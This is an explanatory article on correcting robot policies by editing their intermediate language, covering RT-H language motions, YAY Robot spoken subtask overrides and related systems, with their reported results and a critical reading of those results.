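# Correcting robot behavior by editing intermediate language and reasoning

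## What does it mean to correct a robot through its own intermediate text?

Some robots generate text before they move. The text may name the next step of a task ("pick up the sponge"), describe a small movement ("move arm forward"), or set out a longer chain of reasoning about the plan and the objects in view. The motor actions that follow depend partly on that text. A person who sees the robot going wrong can therefore change its movement by editing the text while the robot is working, without taking over the controls. Most research on the method dates from 2024 and later, although engineers had already spent some years looking for ways to correct robots in plain language.

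### Policies, and the text inside them

A policy is the learned model that maps a robot's sensor readings and an instruction to actions. For a robot arm, the sensor readings are usually camera images and joint positions, and an action is a small change in the gripper's position and angle. The policy outputs a new action several times a second.

Most of the policies discussed here come from imitation learning. A human expert performs the task many times, usually by driving the arm, while a computer records what the robot saw and what the arm did at each moment. Training then adjusts the policy until its predicted actions match the recorded ones. With plain copying, small errors compound, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. A policy that errs with probability ε in the situations the expert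 visited can make as many as T²ε mistakes over a run of T steps, because its first mistake may lead to a situation the expert never visited, where it has no recorded actions to copy. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a run of 100 steps, that is up to ten mistakes, compared with 0.1 if the errors did not compound. This is a worst case, but it is a good reason to want a way to intervene partway through a task.

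A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy built by training a vision-language model to output robot actions. The vision-language model has already learned from large amounts of internet text and images, and researchers hope some of this knowledge carries over to the robot. Motor commands have to be converted into a form that a language model can output. *RT-H* (Belkhale, Ding and colleagues, 2024) divides each dimension of the movement into 256 bins, and the model outputs bin numbers much as it would output words. The model can still produce sentences, so it can also write about the next step before it outputs the numbers.

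Belkhale and colleagues express this arrangement as a product of two policies:

π(a, z | o, g) = π_h(z | o, g) · π_l(a | o, g, z)

Here o is the observation, g is the goal as worded in the instruction, z is the intermediate text and a is the action. The high-level policy π_h generates z from o and g. The low-level policy π_l outputs a from o, g and z. The two policies can be two networks or two passes through one network.

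A correction replaces z with some other text z′, and the robot then acts on π_l(a | o, g, z′). The low-level policy keeps the same weights and skills, and only its input changes. In YAY Robot, the system from *Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024), the low-level policy receives the user's sentence when the user intervenes and the high-level policy's sentence otherwise.

A correction therefore takes effect at once, without retraining, but it can only trigger movements that the low-level policy can already make. The text also leaves many details unspecified. For example, "move arm forward" gives neither the speed nor the exact direction, so the low-level policy has to determine both from the scene and the task.

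### Override, interjection and rewrite

To see where a person can step in, suppose a robot has the instruction "pick up the cup" and is about to close its gripper a few centimetres short of the cup. This invented example resembles a case that Belkhale and colleagues mention, in which a robot closes its gripper too early on a can.

| Text that the person corrects | What the robot had written | What the person supplies | What the low-level policy then receives |
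|---|---|---|---|
| Language motion | "close gripper" | "move arm forward" | "move arm forward" |
| Subtask | "grasp the cup" | "reach closer to the cup" | "reach closer to the cup" |
| Subtask, by way of an interjection | "grasp the cup" | "you're not there yet" | a new subtask from the high-level policy, perhaps "move closer to the cup" |
| Reasoning chain | "The gripper is at the cup. Next movement: close gripper." | "The gripper is still short of the cup." | "The gripper is short of the cup. Next movement: move forward." |

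The corrections in the top two rows are overrides, meaning the person's words become z and the high-level policy has no effect until the person stops. A language motion (a phrase for a small movement) covers a brief stretch of motion, so the person may have to supply several in a row. A subtask (a short command for one step of a longer task) covers a longer stretch and leaves more of the movement to be determined by the low-level policy.

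An interjection enters one stage earlier. The high-level policy takes the remark as an additional input u and generates the new subtask itself, so z comes from π_h(z | o, g, u). This lets people talk as they normally would, with complaints and preferences as well as commands, but they give up some control because the high-level policy may misinterpret the remark and generate the wrong subtask.

In a rewrite, someone edits a reasoning chain before the robot decodes its actions from it. The leading example is embodied chain-of-thought, a method that trains a VLA to write such a chain before acting. The statements in a chain depend on one another, so an editor who changes one may have to change others. If the chain in the example gave the right gripper position but still ended in "close gripper", the low-level policy would receive contradictory text, and it would be hard to predict which part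 would determine the movement.

### Correction by hand

The older ways of correcting a robot do not use language. In teleoperation, a person drives the robot's arm by remote control. In physical guidance, also called kinesthetic teaching, the person takes hold of the arm and moves it.

Both methods allow precise control, but they typically require prior expertise and the user's undivided attention, according to *Correcting Robot Plans with Natural Language Feedback* (Sharma, Sundaralingam and colleagues, 2022). Part of the difficulty is that an assistive arm may have seven or more degrees of freedom, while a wheelchair joystick has two. With the simplest mapping, the user must keep switching between modes, such as one in which the joystick moves the gripper sideways and another in which it tilts the gripper. *No, to the Right* (Cui, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2023) describes the result as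 imprecise and mentally tiring.

Corrections made by hand can also serve as training data. Ross and colleagues introduced the standard method, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The learner runs its own policy, and an expert labels the states it reaches with the action the expert would have taken there. The policy then trains on these labels together with all the earlier data, and the cycle repeats. Because the training data now includes the situations the policy's own mistakes lead to, the upper bound on those mistakes can grow in proportion to T, the number of steps in the task, instead of T², provided that the expert could recover quickly from them.

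The expert must supply a motor action for every label, which is a lot of work. Later variants reduce this work by letting either the person or the policy decide when the person should step in. According to Belkhale and colleagues, the person must still intervene through teleoperation or physical guidance, which non-experts find hard.

### Language corrections before 2024

*Real-time natural language corrections for assistive robotic manipulators* (Broad, Arkin and colleagues, 2017) was an early attempt to replace the joystick with speech. Its system used the Distributed Correspondence Graph, a model for working out what an instruction refers to, which Howard, Tellex and Roy proposed in *A natural language planner interface for mobile manipulators* (2014). The model represents the meaning of a verb phrase as planning constraints, which specify the regions the robot should reach and the states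 it should avoid. A motion planner then searches for movements that satisfy them. Cui and colleagues credit the system with real-time corrections from little data, but call its groundings brittle because engineers had to define every kind of correction by hand. The system also needed a full model of how the environment behaves.

Sharma and colleagues replaced the hand-made list with a trained neural network. The network takes an image of the scene, the robot's position and a sentence, and outputs a map that assigns a cost to every position. The planner adds this map to the costs it was already minimising. A constraint such as "go slower" or "stay away from the bottle" remains in force. If the sentence names an intermediate goal, the original goal is suspended until the robot gets near the intermediate one.

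They tested this mainly in simulation, on a tabletop with two household objects. The planner alone failed on 6.4% of the problems, usually because it moved greedily towards the goal and got stuck behind something. One correction fixed 81% of those failures and two fixed 93%, which raised overall success from 94% to 99%. Most of that reliability came from the planner, which still knew the coordinates of the goal. When the sentence alone specified the goal, success fell to 65%. Results also varied widely with the wording, even on problems the planner could solve. Instructions to stay away from an object worked 95% of the time, but instructions to go to the left of one worked only 45% of the time, or 12% when the path was long. On a real arm, the system handled 17 of 20 new phrasings but only 4 of 10 objects absent from its training data.

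In LILAC, a system by Cui and colleagues, a person steers the robot with a joystick and uses language to change what the joystick does. LILAC learns to map the stick's two axes to the six dimensions in which the gripper can move and turn, and the mapping depends on the latest thing the user said. During "pick up the book and insert it into the bookshelf", pushing the stick moves the gripper towards the book or the shelf. After "tilt down a little bit", the same stick adjusts the gripper's angle. A separate language model, GPT-3, classifies each utterance by whether its meaning depends on the scene, as that of "towards the blue marker" does. This lets LILAC learn a correction that means the same thing in every scene, such as "to the left", from a single example.

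Twelve students tried LILAC on desk tasks such as opening a drawer and watering a plant. They also tried a version of the joystick system without corrections and a fully autonomous policy, both trained on the same demonstrations. LILAC had the highest success rate at every stage of the tasks, and its lead was statistically significant for grasping, moving the object and finishing the task. Cui and colleagues also report limits that are relevant to any system of spoken corrections. LILAC interpreted each utterance on its own, so it could not handle "no, the other way" or "undo that". "Rotate" and "tilt" were ambiguous because some users meant their own point of view and others the robot's. Some participants also abandoned the original instruction early and did most of the task one small correction at a time, which is close to ordinary teleoperation but requires more talking.

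In all three systems, the person's language changes a set of constraints, a cost map or the behaviour of a joystick, none of which is language. The robot writes no text of its own, so the person has no sentence to check for errors.

Hu and Clune (2023), in *Thought Cloning*, built an agent that writes such text. Its Thought Generator writes a sentence at every step, and its Action Generator picks an action given that sentence, the mission and what the agent has observed so far. Training penalises errors in both the sentence and the action. This is effectively the two-stage formula, although the agent was not a physical robot. It operated in BabyAI, a simulated grid of rooms with coloured keys, balls, boxes and doors, and had six possible actions. Hu and Clune generated its training sentences by translating the internal states of a hand-coded solver into phrases such as "open red door to explore",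 rather than collecting them from people. The agent solved 96.2% of the test missions, compared with 91.2% for an agent that had learned from the actions alone.

Hu and Clune present the agent's written thoughts as a means of control, and they tested two kinds of intervention. One halted the agent whenever it wrote that it was about to do something forbidden. They tried three definitions of forbidden behaviour: touching any red item, picking up any ball, and picking up the object the mission asked for. In each case, halting removed almost all of the unsafe behaviour without changing the model's weights. This is good evidence that the agent reliably wrote down what it was about to do, but halting only blocks an action, so it does not show that new text would have produced a better one.

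For steering, Hu and Clune replaced the agent's sentences with the solver's. The agent then performed almost perfectly, even on missions much harder than those it usually saw in training, which suggests that its remaining errors came mostly from what it wrote rather than from how it carried out the text. The test was favourable because the solver is always right and its sentences come from the same source as the training data, so the Action Generator never had to deal with unfamiliar wording. They report no trial in which a person wrote the replacement sentences.

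An earlier version of the agent shows the drawback of following the text so closely. It had trained only on correct sentences, so it had never practised recovering from a wrong one. In one run, it wrote a mistaken plan at step 53 to pick up a blue box and was still following it when time ran out at step 2,880. The developers found the cause by reading the text and fixed the problem by gradually making the agent rely on its own sentences during training.

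### What the evidence has to settle

The two-stage formula does not guarantee that the robot will do what the corrected text says. The low-level policy also receives the observation and the goal, and in training these may have been enough to predict the action. In the extreme case, π_l(a | o, g, z) is the same for every z, and editing the text has no effect on the arm's movement. Agreement between the robot's own text and its actions cannot rule this out, because both could follow from the same camera image. The informative test is to change the text while keeping the scene the same, and check whether the movement changes as the words describe. The solver's sentences passed something like this test in a grid world with six actions, but a real arm moves continuously and has to cope with objects that slip and people who choose their own words.

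Overriding the robot's intermediate text leaves the weights of both policies unchanged, so the high-level policy will tend to write the same mistaken text when it sees the same scene again. Shi and colleagues criticize earlier shared-control systems on these grounds, because people had to keep correcting them indefinitely. They instead store each correction with what the robot saw at that moment and train the high-level policy on the pairs, which amounts to DAgger with sentences in place of motor commands. OLAF uses the person's words to produce new target actions for the motor skills themselves. Both approaches are judged by how well the robot performs afterwards without human correction.

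## What happens when a person overrides the robot's next movement?

A language motion is the smallest unit of text that a person can correct. The main system built around it is RT-H (Robot Transformer with Action Hierarchies), which Belkhale and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Stanford presented at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in 2024. RT-H predicts a language motion at every time step, so a person can redirect the arm mid-movement. But the person has to think in terms of movements such as "up", "forward" and "close gripper" rather than tasks such as "put the lid on the jar".

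### Two queries to one model

RT-H is based on RT-2, an earlier VLA that predicts actions directly from the image and the instruction. Both use PaLI-X, a vision-language model with 55 billion parameters, 22 billion of them in the image encoder. The encoder stays frozen while the rest of the model trains on robot data.

RT-H runs the model twice at each time step. If the task is to close a pistachio jar, the high-level pass receives the camera image and the question "What skill should the robot do to close the pistachio jar?" It outputs a language motion, such as "move arm forward". The low-level pass receives the same image and a question containing both the task and this language motion. It outputs a string of bin numbers for the change in the gripper's position and angle, the opening or closing of the gripper, and a flag that ends the attempt.

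One set of weights handles both queries. Belkhale and colleagues devoted a quarter of the training samples to each query and the other half to PaLI-X's original image-and-text training data. They also built a variant, RT-H-Joint, that writes the motion and then the action in response to a single query. It did about as well on the real robot but was somewhat less accurate at predicting recorded actions. Having two queries is convenient for correction because the low-level query includes the language motion, which a person can replace with their own phrase.

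Running such a large model twice in a row would double the time per step. RT-H avoids most of this delay by predicting the language motion one step ahead. The low-level pass computes an action from the motion predicted at the previous step while the high-level pass predicts the next motion, and the two run as a batch. Belkhale and colleagues considered refreshing the motion only once every few steps, but decided against it because the robot may need to switch motions between refreshes.

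### Labels from the robot's own movements

To train this way, RT-H needs a language motion for every time step of its 100,000 demonstrations. Of these, 70,000 covered six kinds of task and came from a kitchen dataset that RT-2 had also used. The other 30,000 were new and covered 24 more kinds. Human labellers worded the same motion inconsistently, marked transitions between motions at the wrong moment, and misjudged directions because of the camera angle. GPT-4V, a leading vision-language model at the time, did not produce reasonable labels either.

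Belkhale and colleagues therefore computed the labels from the robot's record of its own movement. This record has nine dimensions: three for the arm's position, three for its rotation, two for the mobile base and one for the gripper. Each dimension corresponds to a pair of phrases, such as "up" and "down". The program drops every dimension whose change is below a "small action" threshold, then joins the phrases for the rest in order of size. Suppose that the arm moves 8 units forward, 3 down and 1 to the left, and that the threshold is 2 units. The label would be "move arm forward and down". (These numbers are invented.)

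The procedure is the same for every task and can produce more than 2,500 different labels, but far fewer are in regular use. For a comparison described below, Belkhale and colleagues chose 256 categories, a number meant to be similar to the number of language motions actively used in the dataset.

Labels made in this way predict actions well because they are summaries of those actions. If the label z is an exact function of the action a, the uncertainty about the action, written H, splits into two parts:

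H(a | o, g) = H(z | o, g) + H(a | o, g, z)

The left side is the uncertainty about the action, given the observation o and the goal g. The right side is the uncertainty about the label plus the uncertainty about the action that remains once the label is known. Knowing the label therefore reduces uncertainty about the action by exactly the amount of uncertainty there was about the label. The label adds nothing when the scene and the task leave only one sensible motion, but it is very informative when the arm could reasonably go left or close its gripper.

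Belkhale and colleagues measured the effect using demonstrations held back from training. They calculated the mean squared error between the predicted actions and the recorded ones.

| Held-back data | RT-2 (no language motion) | RT-H-Joint | RT-H with its own predicted motion | RT-H with the true motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 30.2 | 28.2 | 24.9 | 17.9 |
| Diverse (the new tasks) | 27.7 | 25.4 | 23.6 | 17.8 |

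Replacing RT-H's own motion with the true one reduced the error by 28% on the kitchen data and 25% on the new tasks, so much of the error came from choosing the wrong motion. But this comparison overstates the benefit of the true motion, because the program derived it from the same action that the model had to predict, so it contains part of the answer. A person correcting the robot has no recorded action to summarise. They also tend to step in after the robot has left the path an expert would have taken, whereas the held-back demonstrations were recorded by experts.

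The wording of the labels matters too. In one variant, Belkhale and colleagues kept the same categories of language motion but replaced each label with an arbitrary number, and the robot's success rate dropped sharply. Arbitrary numbers lack the shared words that let a language model apply what it learns about "move arm forward" to "move arm forward and left". Another variant used 256 categories that an algorithm found by grouping similar actions. It did slightly worse than RT-H on average but better on opening and closing the jar, the hardest tasks, possibly because its categories described the movement more precisely. Neither variant would be much use for correction by hand, since a person would have to know which movement each number stands for.

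More detailed phrases, such as "move arm forward slowly", would give the low-level policy more information, but the high-level policy would find them harder to predict. Phrases that mention objects, such as "grasp the object handle", cannot come from movement data alone, because that data does not record what is in front of the gripper. *MotIF* (2024), which trains models to judge whether a robot moved as described, relies on human annotators because automatic labels of this kind only suit motions shorter than about ten video frames. Its own motions last more than 300 frames, and some, such as "make a detour", cannot be identified from a single time step.

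Researchers still use labels derived from movement. Belkhale and colleagues had suggested that language motions might help robots learn from videos of people, and *EgoLAP* (2026) develops a similar idea. A fixed program turns one second of motion by a human hand or a robot's gripper into a short description, and the model learns to predict these descriptions for both. This gives human and robot data a common vocabulary. However, *Robotic VLA Benefits from Joint Learning with Motion Image Diffusion* (2025) compared several training targets and found that verbal descriptions did substantially worse than images showing how each pixel moves. It attributes this to words being discrete and infrequent, while motion is continuous. Language motions may therefore not be the most efficient way to train a policy, but while the robot is working, a person can type a corrected phrase more easily than produce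 a corrected motion image.

### Taking over the words

The operator watches the robot and decides when to intervene, usually when it fails or seems about to. The interface can display the robot's latest language motion, which helps the operator tell whether the robot has predicted the wrong motion or is carrying out the right one badly.

The operator presses a key to put RT-H into correction mode, then types a language motion or uses a hotkey for a common one. A microphone could replace the keyboard. The entered motion overrides the one RT-H predicted. At a fixed rate, the interface prompts the operator to enter a new motion, continue with the current one or leave correction mode. Once the operator leaves, RT-H resumes following its own predictions.

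In two of Belkhale and colleagues' examples, RT-H was attempting the right task and needed only a different motion for a short time. While opening the pistachio jar, it brought its arm in too low to grasp the lid, so the operator told it to move the arm up before it hit the jar. While moving a bowl away from a cereal dispenser, it tried to grasp the bowl before reaching it, so the operator told it to keep moving forward.

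In these examples, the operator has to work out that the arm is too low, translate that into a direction and judge when to stop. RT-H receives the direction but not the explanation behind it. This is easier than controlling every joint, but the operator still has to pay close attention.

### How one phrase produces different movements

The low-level pass still receives the image and the task during a correction, so the same phrase can produce different movements. Belkhale and colleagues call this contextuality. In their recorded examples, a robot told to "move arm forward" near a napkin dispenser moves its arm towards the dispenser and tilts it slightly, ready to grasp a napkin. Given the same phrase near the cereal dispenser, it follows a slightly downward path and turns the gripper to avoid a collision. Told to "move arm left", it positions an oatmeal packet above a bowl in one task and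 fits a lid onto a jar in another.

The RT-H researchers had tried fixed, pre-programmed versions of each motion but found them impractical because, for many motions, no single version could make progress safely and efficiently in every situation. In the held-out demonstrations, time steps labelled "move arm forward" have an average forward movement of 7.7 in the dataset's units, with a standard deviation of 6.2. Vertical movement averages only −1.4, but its standard deviation is 3.2, so the arm often rises or dips as it goes forward. These figures describe the human demonstrators' movements and show how much variation the policy had to learn. The evidence that RT-H adapts its own movements is qualitative and comes from the recorded examples.

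Because the robot interprets a phrase in context, the operator can leave the exact angle and speed to it. This makes correction easier but also gives the operator less control. If the low-level policy has misjudged where the jar is, it may respond to "move arm left" by moving the arm toward the wrong place, and the operator can't point out the error with that phrase.

Belkhale and colleagues also tested motions that RT-H would not normally make in a given task. When the task was to pull a napkin out of its dispenser, they told it to move "right and down" in one run and "up and backward" in another, and it did both correctly. While it was closing the pistachio jar, they told it to move away from the jar, which is rarely useful for that task, and it did. In both tests, the movement changed with the phrase while the task stayed the same. These are selected examples without a success rate, but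 RT-H evidently did more than repeat the usual movements for each task.

VLAs in general cannot be assumed to follow such corrections. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested five VLAs in simulation by adding a movement correction to the original instruction. The corrections turned fewer failed attempts into successes than retrying with a different random seed did. Park and colleagues suspect the training data is the cause, because standard robot datasets attach one instruction to an entire demonstration. The instruction identifies the task but stays the same while the robot approaches, grasps and lifts, so a model has little chance to learn how words should change a movement.

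To test this explanation, they kept the demonstrations unchanged and added descriptions of the robot's movement in each segment. Models trained on these descriptions moved in the direction a correction specified in about 84% of episodes, compared with about 53% for the original models and 50% expected by chance. This supports RT-H's approach of labelling every time step, although task success did not consistently improve.

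Park and colleagues also place RT-H among systems whose low-level policy carries out predefined commands. RT-H's unusual instructions for the napkin and the jar were new to those tasks but consisted of directions that its labelling program uses, so they do not show that RT-H could follow "go around the back" or "hold it by the rim". *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026) widens the range of commands by training on small motions, subtasks and image coordinates.

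### How much live correction helped

The main test used eight of the hardest tasks in the training data:

- turning a bowl upright
- opening the pistachio jar
- closing the pistachio jar
- moving a bowl away from the cereal dispenser
- putting a bowl under the cereal dispenser
- placing an oatmeal packet in a bowl
- taking a scooper from a basket
- pulling a napkin from its dispenser

Each method had ten trials on each of eight tasks. RT-2 succeeded in 25% of its trials. RT-H working alone succeeded in 40%, but it failed every trial on two of the tasks. When a person corrected its language motions, RT-H's success rate was "near perfect", and very high even on the tasks that demand the most precision.

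There were few trials, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. For a success rate of 40% in 80 trials, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 51%. Results for single tasks are much less certain. Even ten successes in ten trials would be consistent with a true success rate as low as 72%.

RT-H often failed at only one or two stages of a task. For example, it picked up the upturned bowl in half of its trials, compared with 20% for RT-2, but then had trouble rotating it. When moving a bowl away from the dispenser, it struggled to grasp the thin rim. A person could often get it past such a stage with a few phrases at the right moment, and it could do the rest without help.

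Belkhale and colleagues conclude that predicting the language motion is often the bottleneck in RT-H's performance. An override adds no new skills, so the low-level policy must already have been able to make the necessary movements. They therefore also trained RT-H on recorded corrections, and the results compared well with those from training on teleoperated corrections.

The success rate measures the person and the robot together, including the person's eyesight and judgement, so it does not mean that the low-level policy was nearly perfect as well. An operator who watches the arm can keep correcting it, so a series of rough movements can still end in the right place. If "move arm left" takes the lid too far, the operator can correct it with "move arm right". Belkhale and colleagues treat the rate as an upper bound on what RT-H could achieve without help.

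Such repeated adjustments could well take longer than teleoperation. Each time the low-level policy overshoots, the operator has to notice the error, enter the opposite motion and stop it in time, while the policy again determines how far the arm moves at each step. A teleoperator would control the distance directly and could move the arm back.

Live correction also helped with tasks absent from the training data, although here Belkhale and colleagues give demonstrations rather than success rates. RT-H could not unstack a set of cups or put an apple into the pistachio jar by itself. It picked up the cups and carried the apple close to the jar without help, since many of its training tasks begin in much the same way. The operator had to correct only the unfamiliar part that followed, and a few corrections were enough to finish each task.

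## What happens when a person overrides the robot's next subtask?

A person who overrides a subtask can ask for more in one sentence than RT-H's language motions allow. With YAY Robot, which Shi and colleagues at Stanford and UC Berkeley presented in 2024, a person can say "use the sponge to open the bag wider". YAY Robot also responds to small adjustments such as "move a bit to the left", so a person can give directions when naming a whole step isn't enough.

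An override adds no new skills, so much of the work on YAY Robot happened before anyone corrected it, when operators recorded demonstrations.

### A new command every four seconds

YAY Robot runs on ALOHA, a low-cost two-armed robot with a camera on each wrist, one in front and one overhead. Two separate networks control it.

The low-level policy takes the current camera images, the arms' joint positions and one command, and outputs 14 target joint positions, seven for each arm. It is a modified version of ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers), an imitation-learning method that predicts a short sequence of actions at a time. A language model called DistilBERT converts the command into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. The embedding sets a scaling factor and an offset for the features that the network extracts from the images, a technique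 known as FiLM, so the command can change how the policy processes the scene. Shi and colleagues first tried to combine words and images through cross-attention, without success.

The high-level policy receives up to four recent images from each camera, spaced one second apart. It doesn't compose a sentence word by word. It outputs an embedding e, which a program compares with the embedding e_l of every command l in the training data. The probability of each command is

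P(l | o) = exp(cos(e, e_l) / τ) / Σ_k exp(cos(e, e_k) / τ)

Here o is the set of recent images, and the sum runs over all known commands k. The cosine similarity, cos, is highest when two embeddings point in the same direction. The learned number τ controls how strongly the probability is concentrated on the closest match. The robot uses the most probable command, whose embedding is nearest to e.

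The high-level policy picks a command every four seconds, the average length of a skill according to Shi and colleagues. They also shifted its training targets slightly ahead in time, so that it tends to predict the next command as the current skill ends. It picks from a list of commands that people spoke during data collection, so it cannot produce any others.

Neither network receives an overall instruction like the goal g in the two-stage formula, and the high-level policy doesn't receive its own earlier commands either. When Shi and colleagues included those commands, the policy tended to copy the last one. Leaving them out avoids this problem, but a correction then affects the high-level policy's input only by changing the scene.

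### "Stop", then a correction

A person who wants to intervene says "stop" into a microphone near the robot ("pardon" also works), then says what the robot should do. Shi and colleagues write the rule for switching between the two sources of commands as follows:

π_deploy(a_t | o_{t−k:t}) = π_L(a_t | o_t, l_user) if the person intervenes

π_deploy(a_t | o_{t−k:t}) = π_L(a_t | o_t, l_H) otherwise

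Here π_L is the low-level policy, a_t is the action at time t, o_t is the current observation, and o_{t−k:t} is the recent history of observations. The person's sentence is l_user, and l_H is the high-level policy's most probable command.

The person's sentence goes straight to the low-level policy, so it doesn't have to be in the list of known commands. In one test, the robot did the right thing when told to "grasp" an object, although its training data contained only "pick up". This is an easy case, because the two phrases mean the same thing and DistilBERT had learned about both from ordinary text. The test gives little evidence of how the robot would respond to a sentence that asks for an unfamiliar movement.

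A smaller experiment, meant to compare image encoders, gives some evidence that the command controls what the arms do. After training on 50 demonstrations, the robot had to pick up whichever object the prompt named, which was placed at a random position in a 20 cm square. It reached for the correct object in every trial, and picked it up in 90% of trials with the best encoder and 70% with the other two.

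Some of the sentences sound like requests from a customer, such as "I want some M&Ms" in the trail mix task. This sentence is a command in the training data, alongside similar ones for almonds and peanuts, and operators had demonstrated the matching scooping motion. It therefore works as the name of a skill for the low-level policy. "I'm allergic to nuts" would have no such demonstration, and someone would have to work out which ingredients to avoid. Hi Robot, a later system, passes remarks of that kind to its high-level policy instead.

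Stopping the robot is most useful before a step that it can't undo, such as pouring nuts from a scoop. A person who sees the scoop tilting at a bad angle can step in before the nuts spill onto the table and have the robot adjust the scoop or move the bag.

### Recording corrections in advance

Shi and colleagues had operators label the training data by narrating live as they teleoperated the arms. The operator said what they were about to do, such as "pick up the sponge", and then did it. Whisper, a speech-recognition model, transcribed the audio, and a program aligned the text with the recorded movement. Such recordings are usually labelled by watching the video afterwards and marking where each skill starts and ends, which is slow when a single demonstration contains dozens of skills.

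| Task | Demonstrations | Narrated segments | Distinct commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag packing | 1,170 | 41,517 | 1,054 |
| Trail mix | 317 | 7,008 | 104 |
| Plate cleaning | 265 | 3,236 | 33 |

A policy trained on everything operators did may learn their mistakes. To make the mistakes easier to remove, operators pressed one foot pedal when announcing a new step and another when announcing a correction. Suppose an operator says "pick up the sponge", closes the gripper too far to the right, then presses the correction pedal and says "move a bit to the left". The program can drop the failed grasp and keep the correction, so the robot learns to recover from that position without learning to get into it.

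The evidence for this filtering is thin. Shi and colleagues tested it on a version of ACT that receives no commands. The policy packed one item in 25% of trials when trained without the mistakes and in 10% when trained on all the data, a difference of three trials with 20 per condition. The other results in bag packing and trail mix differed by at most one trial, and one of these differences favoured the unfiltered data. Shi and colleagues also saw less stable training and occasional odd behaviour with the full dataset, which fits their explanation but doesn't measure its effect.

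A robot may make different mistakes from a human operator, so Shi and colleagues trained policies on the data they had so far and had operators watch the policies run. Whenever an operator wanted to tell the robot something, such as to adjust its gripper slightly, they added that correction to the next round of demonstrations. By the time of the live tests, the low-level policy had been trained on many of the adjustments needed to correct its typical failures.

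The bag-packing demonstrations alone, at 40 to 100 seconds each, amount to 13 to 33 hours of recorded teleoperation. A person can correct the finished robot using only speech because someone had already demonstrated the corrections by hand.

### Success with and without a person speaking

The three test tasks all require both arms:

- **Bag packing:** put a marker pen, a tape holder and a sponge into a small ziploc bag. The tape holder has a clearance of about 2 mm, and the sponge may need squeezing.
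- **Trail mix:** scoop three ingredients one after another and pour them into a transparent bag.
- **Plate cleaning:** pick up a plate and a sponge, hold the plate at a bowl and wipe off 12 sticky gummy bears.

Each condition had 20 trials. An item counted as packed only if the earlier ones stayed in the bag. The second trail mix ingredient counted only if the robot spilled less than a quarter of the scoop. The score for the last stage of plate cleaning was the share of the 12 gummies that the robot removed.

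Shi and colleagues give exact success rates for the robot working alone, but in the text they give the benefit of live corrections as a range for each task: 25 to 50 percentage points in bag packing, 30 to 45 in trail mix and 15 to 25 in plate cleaning. The last column below adds these ranges to the unaided rates, capped at 100%. The "single network" is ACT trained on the same demonstrations without a high-level policy or commands.

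| Stage | Single network | YAY Robot alone | YAY Robot with live corrections (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag: 1 item | 25% | 65% | 90–100% |
| Bag: 2 items | 0% | 20% | 45–70% |
| Bag: 3 items | 0% | 0% | 25–50% |
| Trail mix: 1 ingredient | 60% | 55% | 85–100% |
| Trail mix: 2 ingredients | 20% | 35% | 65–80% |
| Trail mix: 3 ingredients | 5% | 20% | 50–65% |
| Plate: pick up plate and sponge | 80% | 85% | 100% |
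| Plate: gummies removed | 55% | 60% | 75–85% |

The paper's introduction describes the improvement from live corrections as "from 15% to 50%". This is almost certainly the range of the gains, not a rise in the success rate from 15% to 50%, because none of the unaided rates is 15%. The smallest gain was 15 percentage points, in plate cleaning, and the largest was 50 points, in bag packing. The introduction's other headline figure, 15% to 45%, matches the range of gains without human help after Shi and colleagues trained the high-level policy on the corrections. They also cite an improvement of 20%, which is the average gain per stage from that training.

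The ranges must be in percentage points, because the robot never packed all three items without help and a relative increase from zero is undefined. With corrections, it packed all three in between 5 and 10 of the 20 trials. This is the clearest case of a person's words making a task possible, although the robot still failed at least half the time. The gain in picking up the plate and sponge is much less certain, because three more successes in 20 trials could easily be chance.

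Unaided bag packing also got harder as it went on. The robot packed the first item in 65% of trials. At that rate for all three items, it would have finished about 27% of trials, but it finished none. Each item leaves less room for the next, and the more inventive corrections helped with this, such as "shake the bag", "rotate the tape holder" or using the sponge to widen the opening. Corrections also helped in situations that were rare or absent in the demonstrations, such as when the pen slid under the transparent bag.

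The people who gave the corrections had no background in computer science or robotics research, which shows that the job doesn't require knowing how the networks work. They had also collected the demonstrations, so they had spent hours driving the arms and knew which adjustments the robot had practised, and the low-level policy had learned from their own phrasing. Shi and colleagues take the operators' lack of technical background as a sign that ordinary users could correct the robot, but the trials don't measure how well a newcomer without these advantages would do.

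Shi and colleagues call this condition "oracle corrections" and treat its results as an upper bound on what a high-level policy could achieve with the same low-level policy. The operators may not have chosen the best command every time, though, so the true limit could be somewhat higher.

### What the high-level policy contributes

Both networks had learned from data that included corrections, but before any further training the high-level policy rarely chose a correction and mostly picked the main steps of the task. One likely reason is that a policy that always picks the most probable command tends to favour frequent ones. In the bag-packing data, the most frequent commands name steps such as picking up an object, while the corrections are more varied and each is less common. The low-level policy could already carry out "move to the left", but it needed a person to request it.

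Even so, the high-level policy did more than issue the steps in order. When Shi and colleagues replaced it with a fixed script, the best sequence of commands they had seen in the robot's own runs, success fell by up to 30 percentage points. A script moves on to "put the sponge into the bag" whether or not the robot is holding the sponge. The learned policy receives recent images, so it can choose "pick up the sponge" again after a failed grasp. Retrying is a crude form of correction, and it doesn't help much if the robot fails each time for the same reason.

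The single network has no such choice of commands, and its results suggest that the choice matters most in longer tasks. It did about as well as YAY Robot on the first trail mix ingredient, but fell behind by only three trials on each of the second and third. The first stage of bag packing is better evidence because the gap is larger, with YAY Robot succeeding in 13 of 20 trials and the single network in 5.

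In another variant, Shi and colleagues gave each of the 1,054 bag-packing commands an arbitrary number and trained the high-level policy to predict the number instead of an embedding. Performance fell, and the policy sometimes made unreasonable choices. This is probably because operators narrated in their own words, so the list of commands includes "put the sponge into the bag", "put the sponge in the bag" and "insert the sponge into the bag". These commands have similar embeddings, but their numbers are unrelated, so a policy that predicts numbers can't learn one command from examples of another. This agrees with the result for RT-H's language motions, although the two systems are quite different.

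Shi and colleagues also tried GPT-4V as the high-level policy, without training it on any robot data. Their prompt described the task and the cameras and listed 50 useful commands. Every four seconds, GPT-4V received new images and had to select a command. It usually made two or three sensible choices before it lost track of where things were. In one run, it judged that the robot had picked up the sponge and chose "put the sponge in the bag", but the sponge was still on the table, some way from the gripper. Neither using only the front camera nor using phone photographs from more convenient angles solved the problem.

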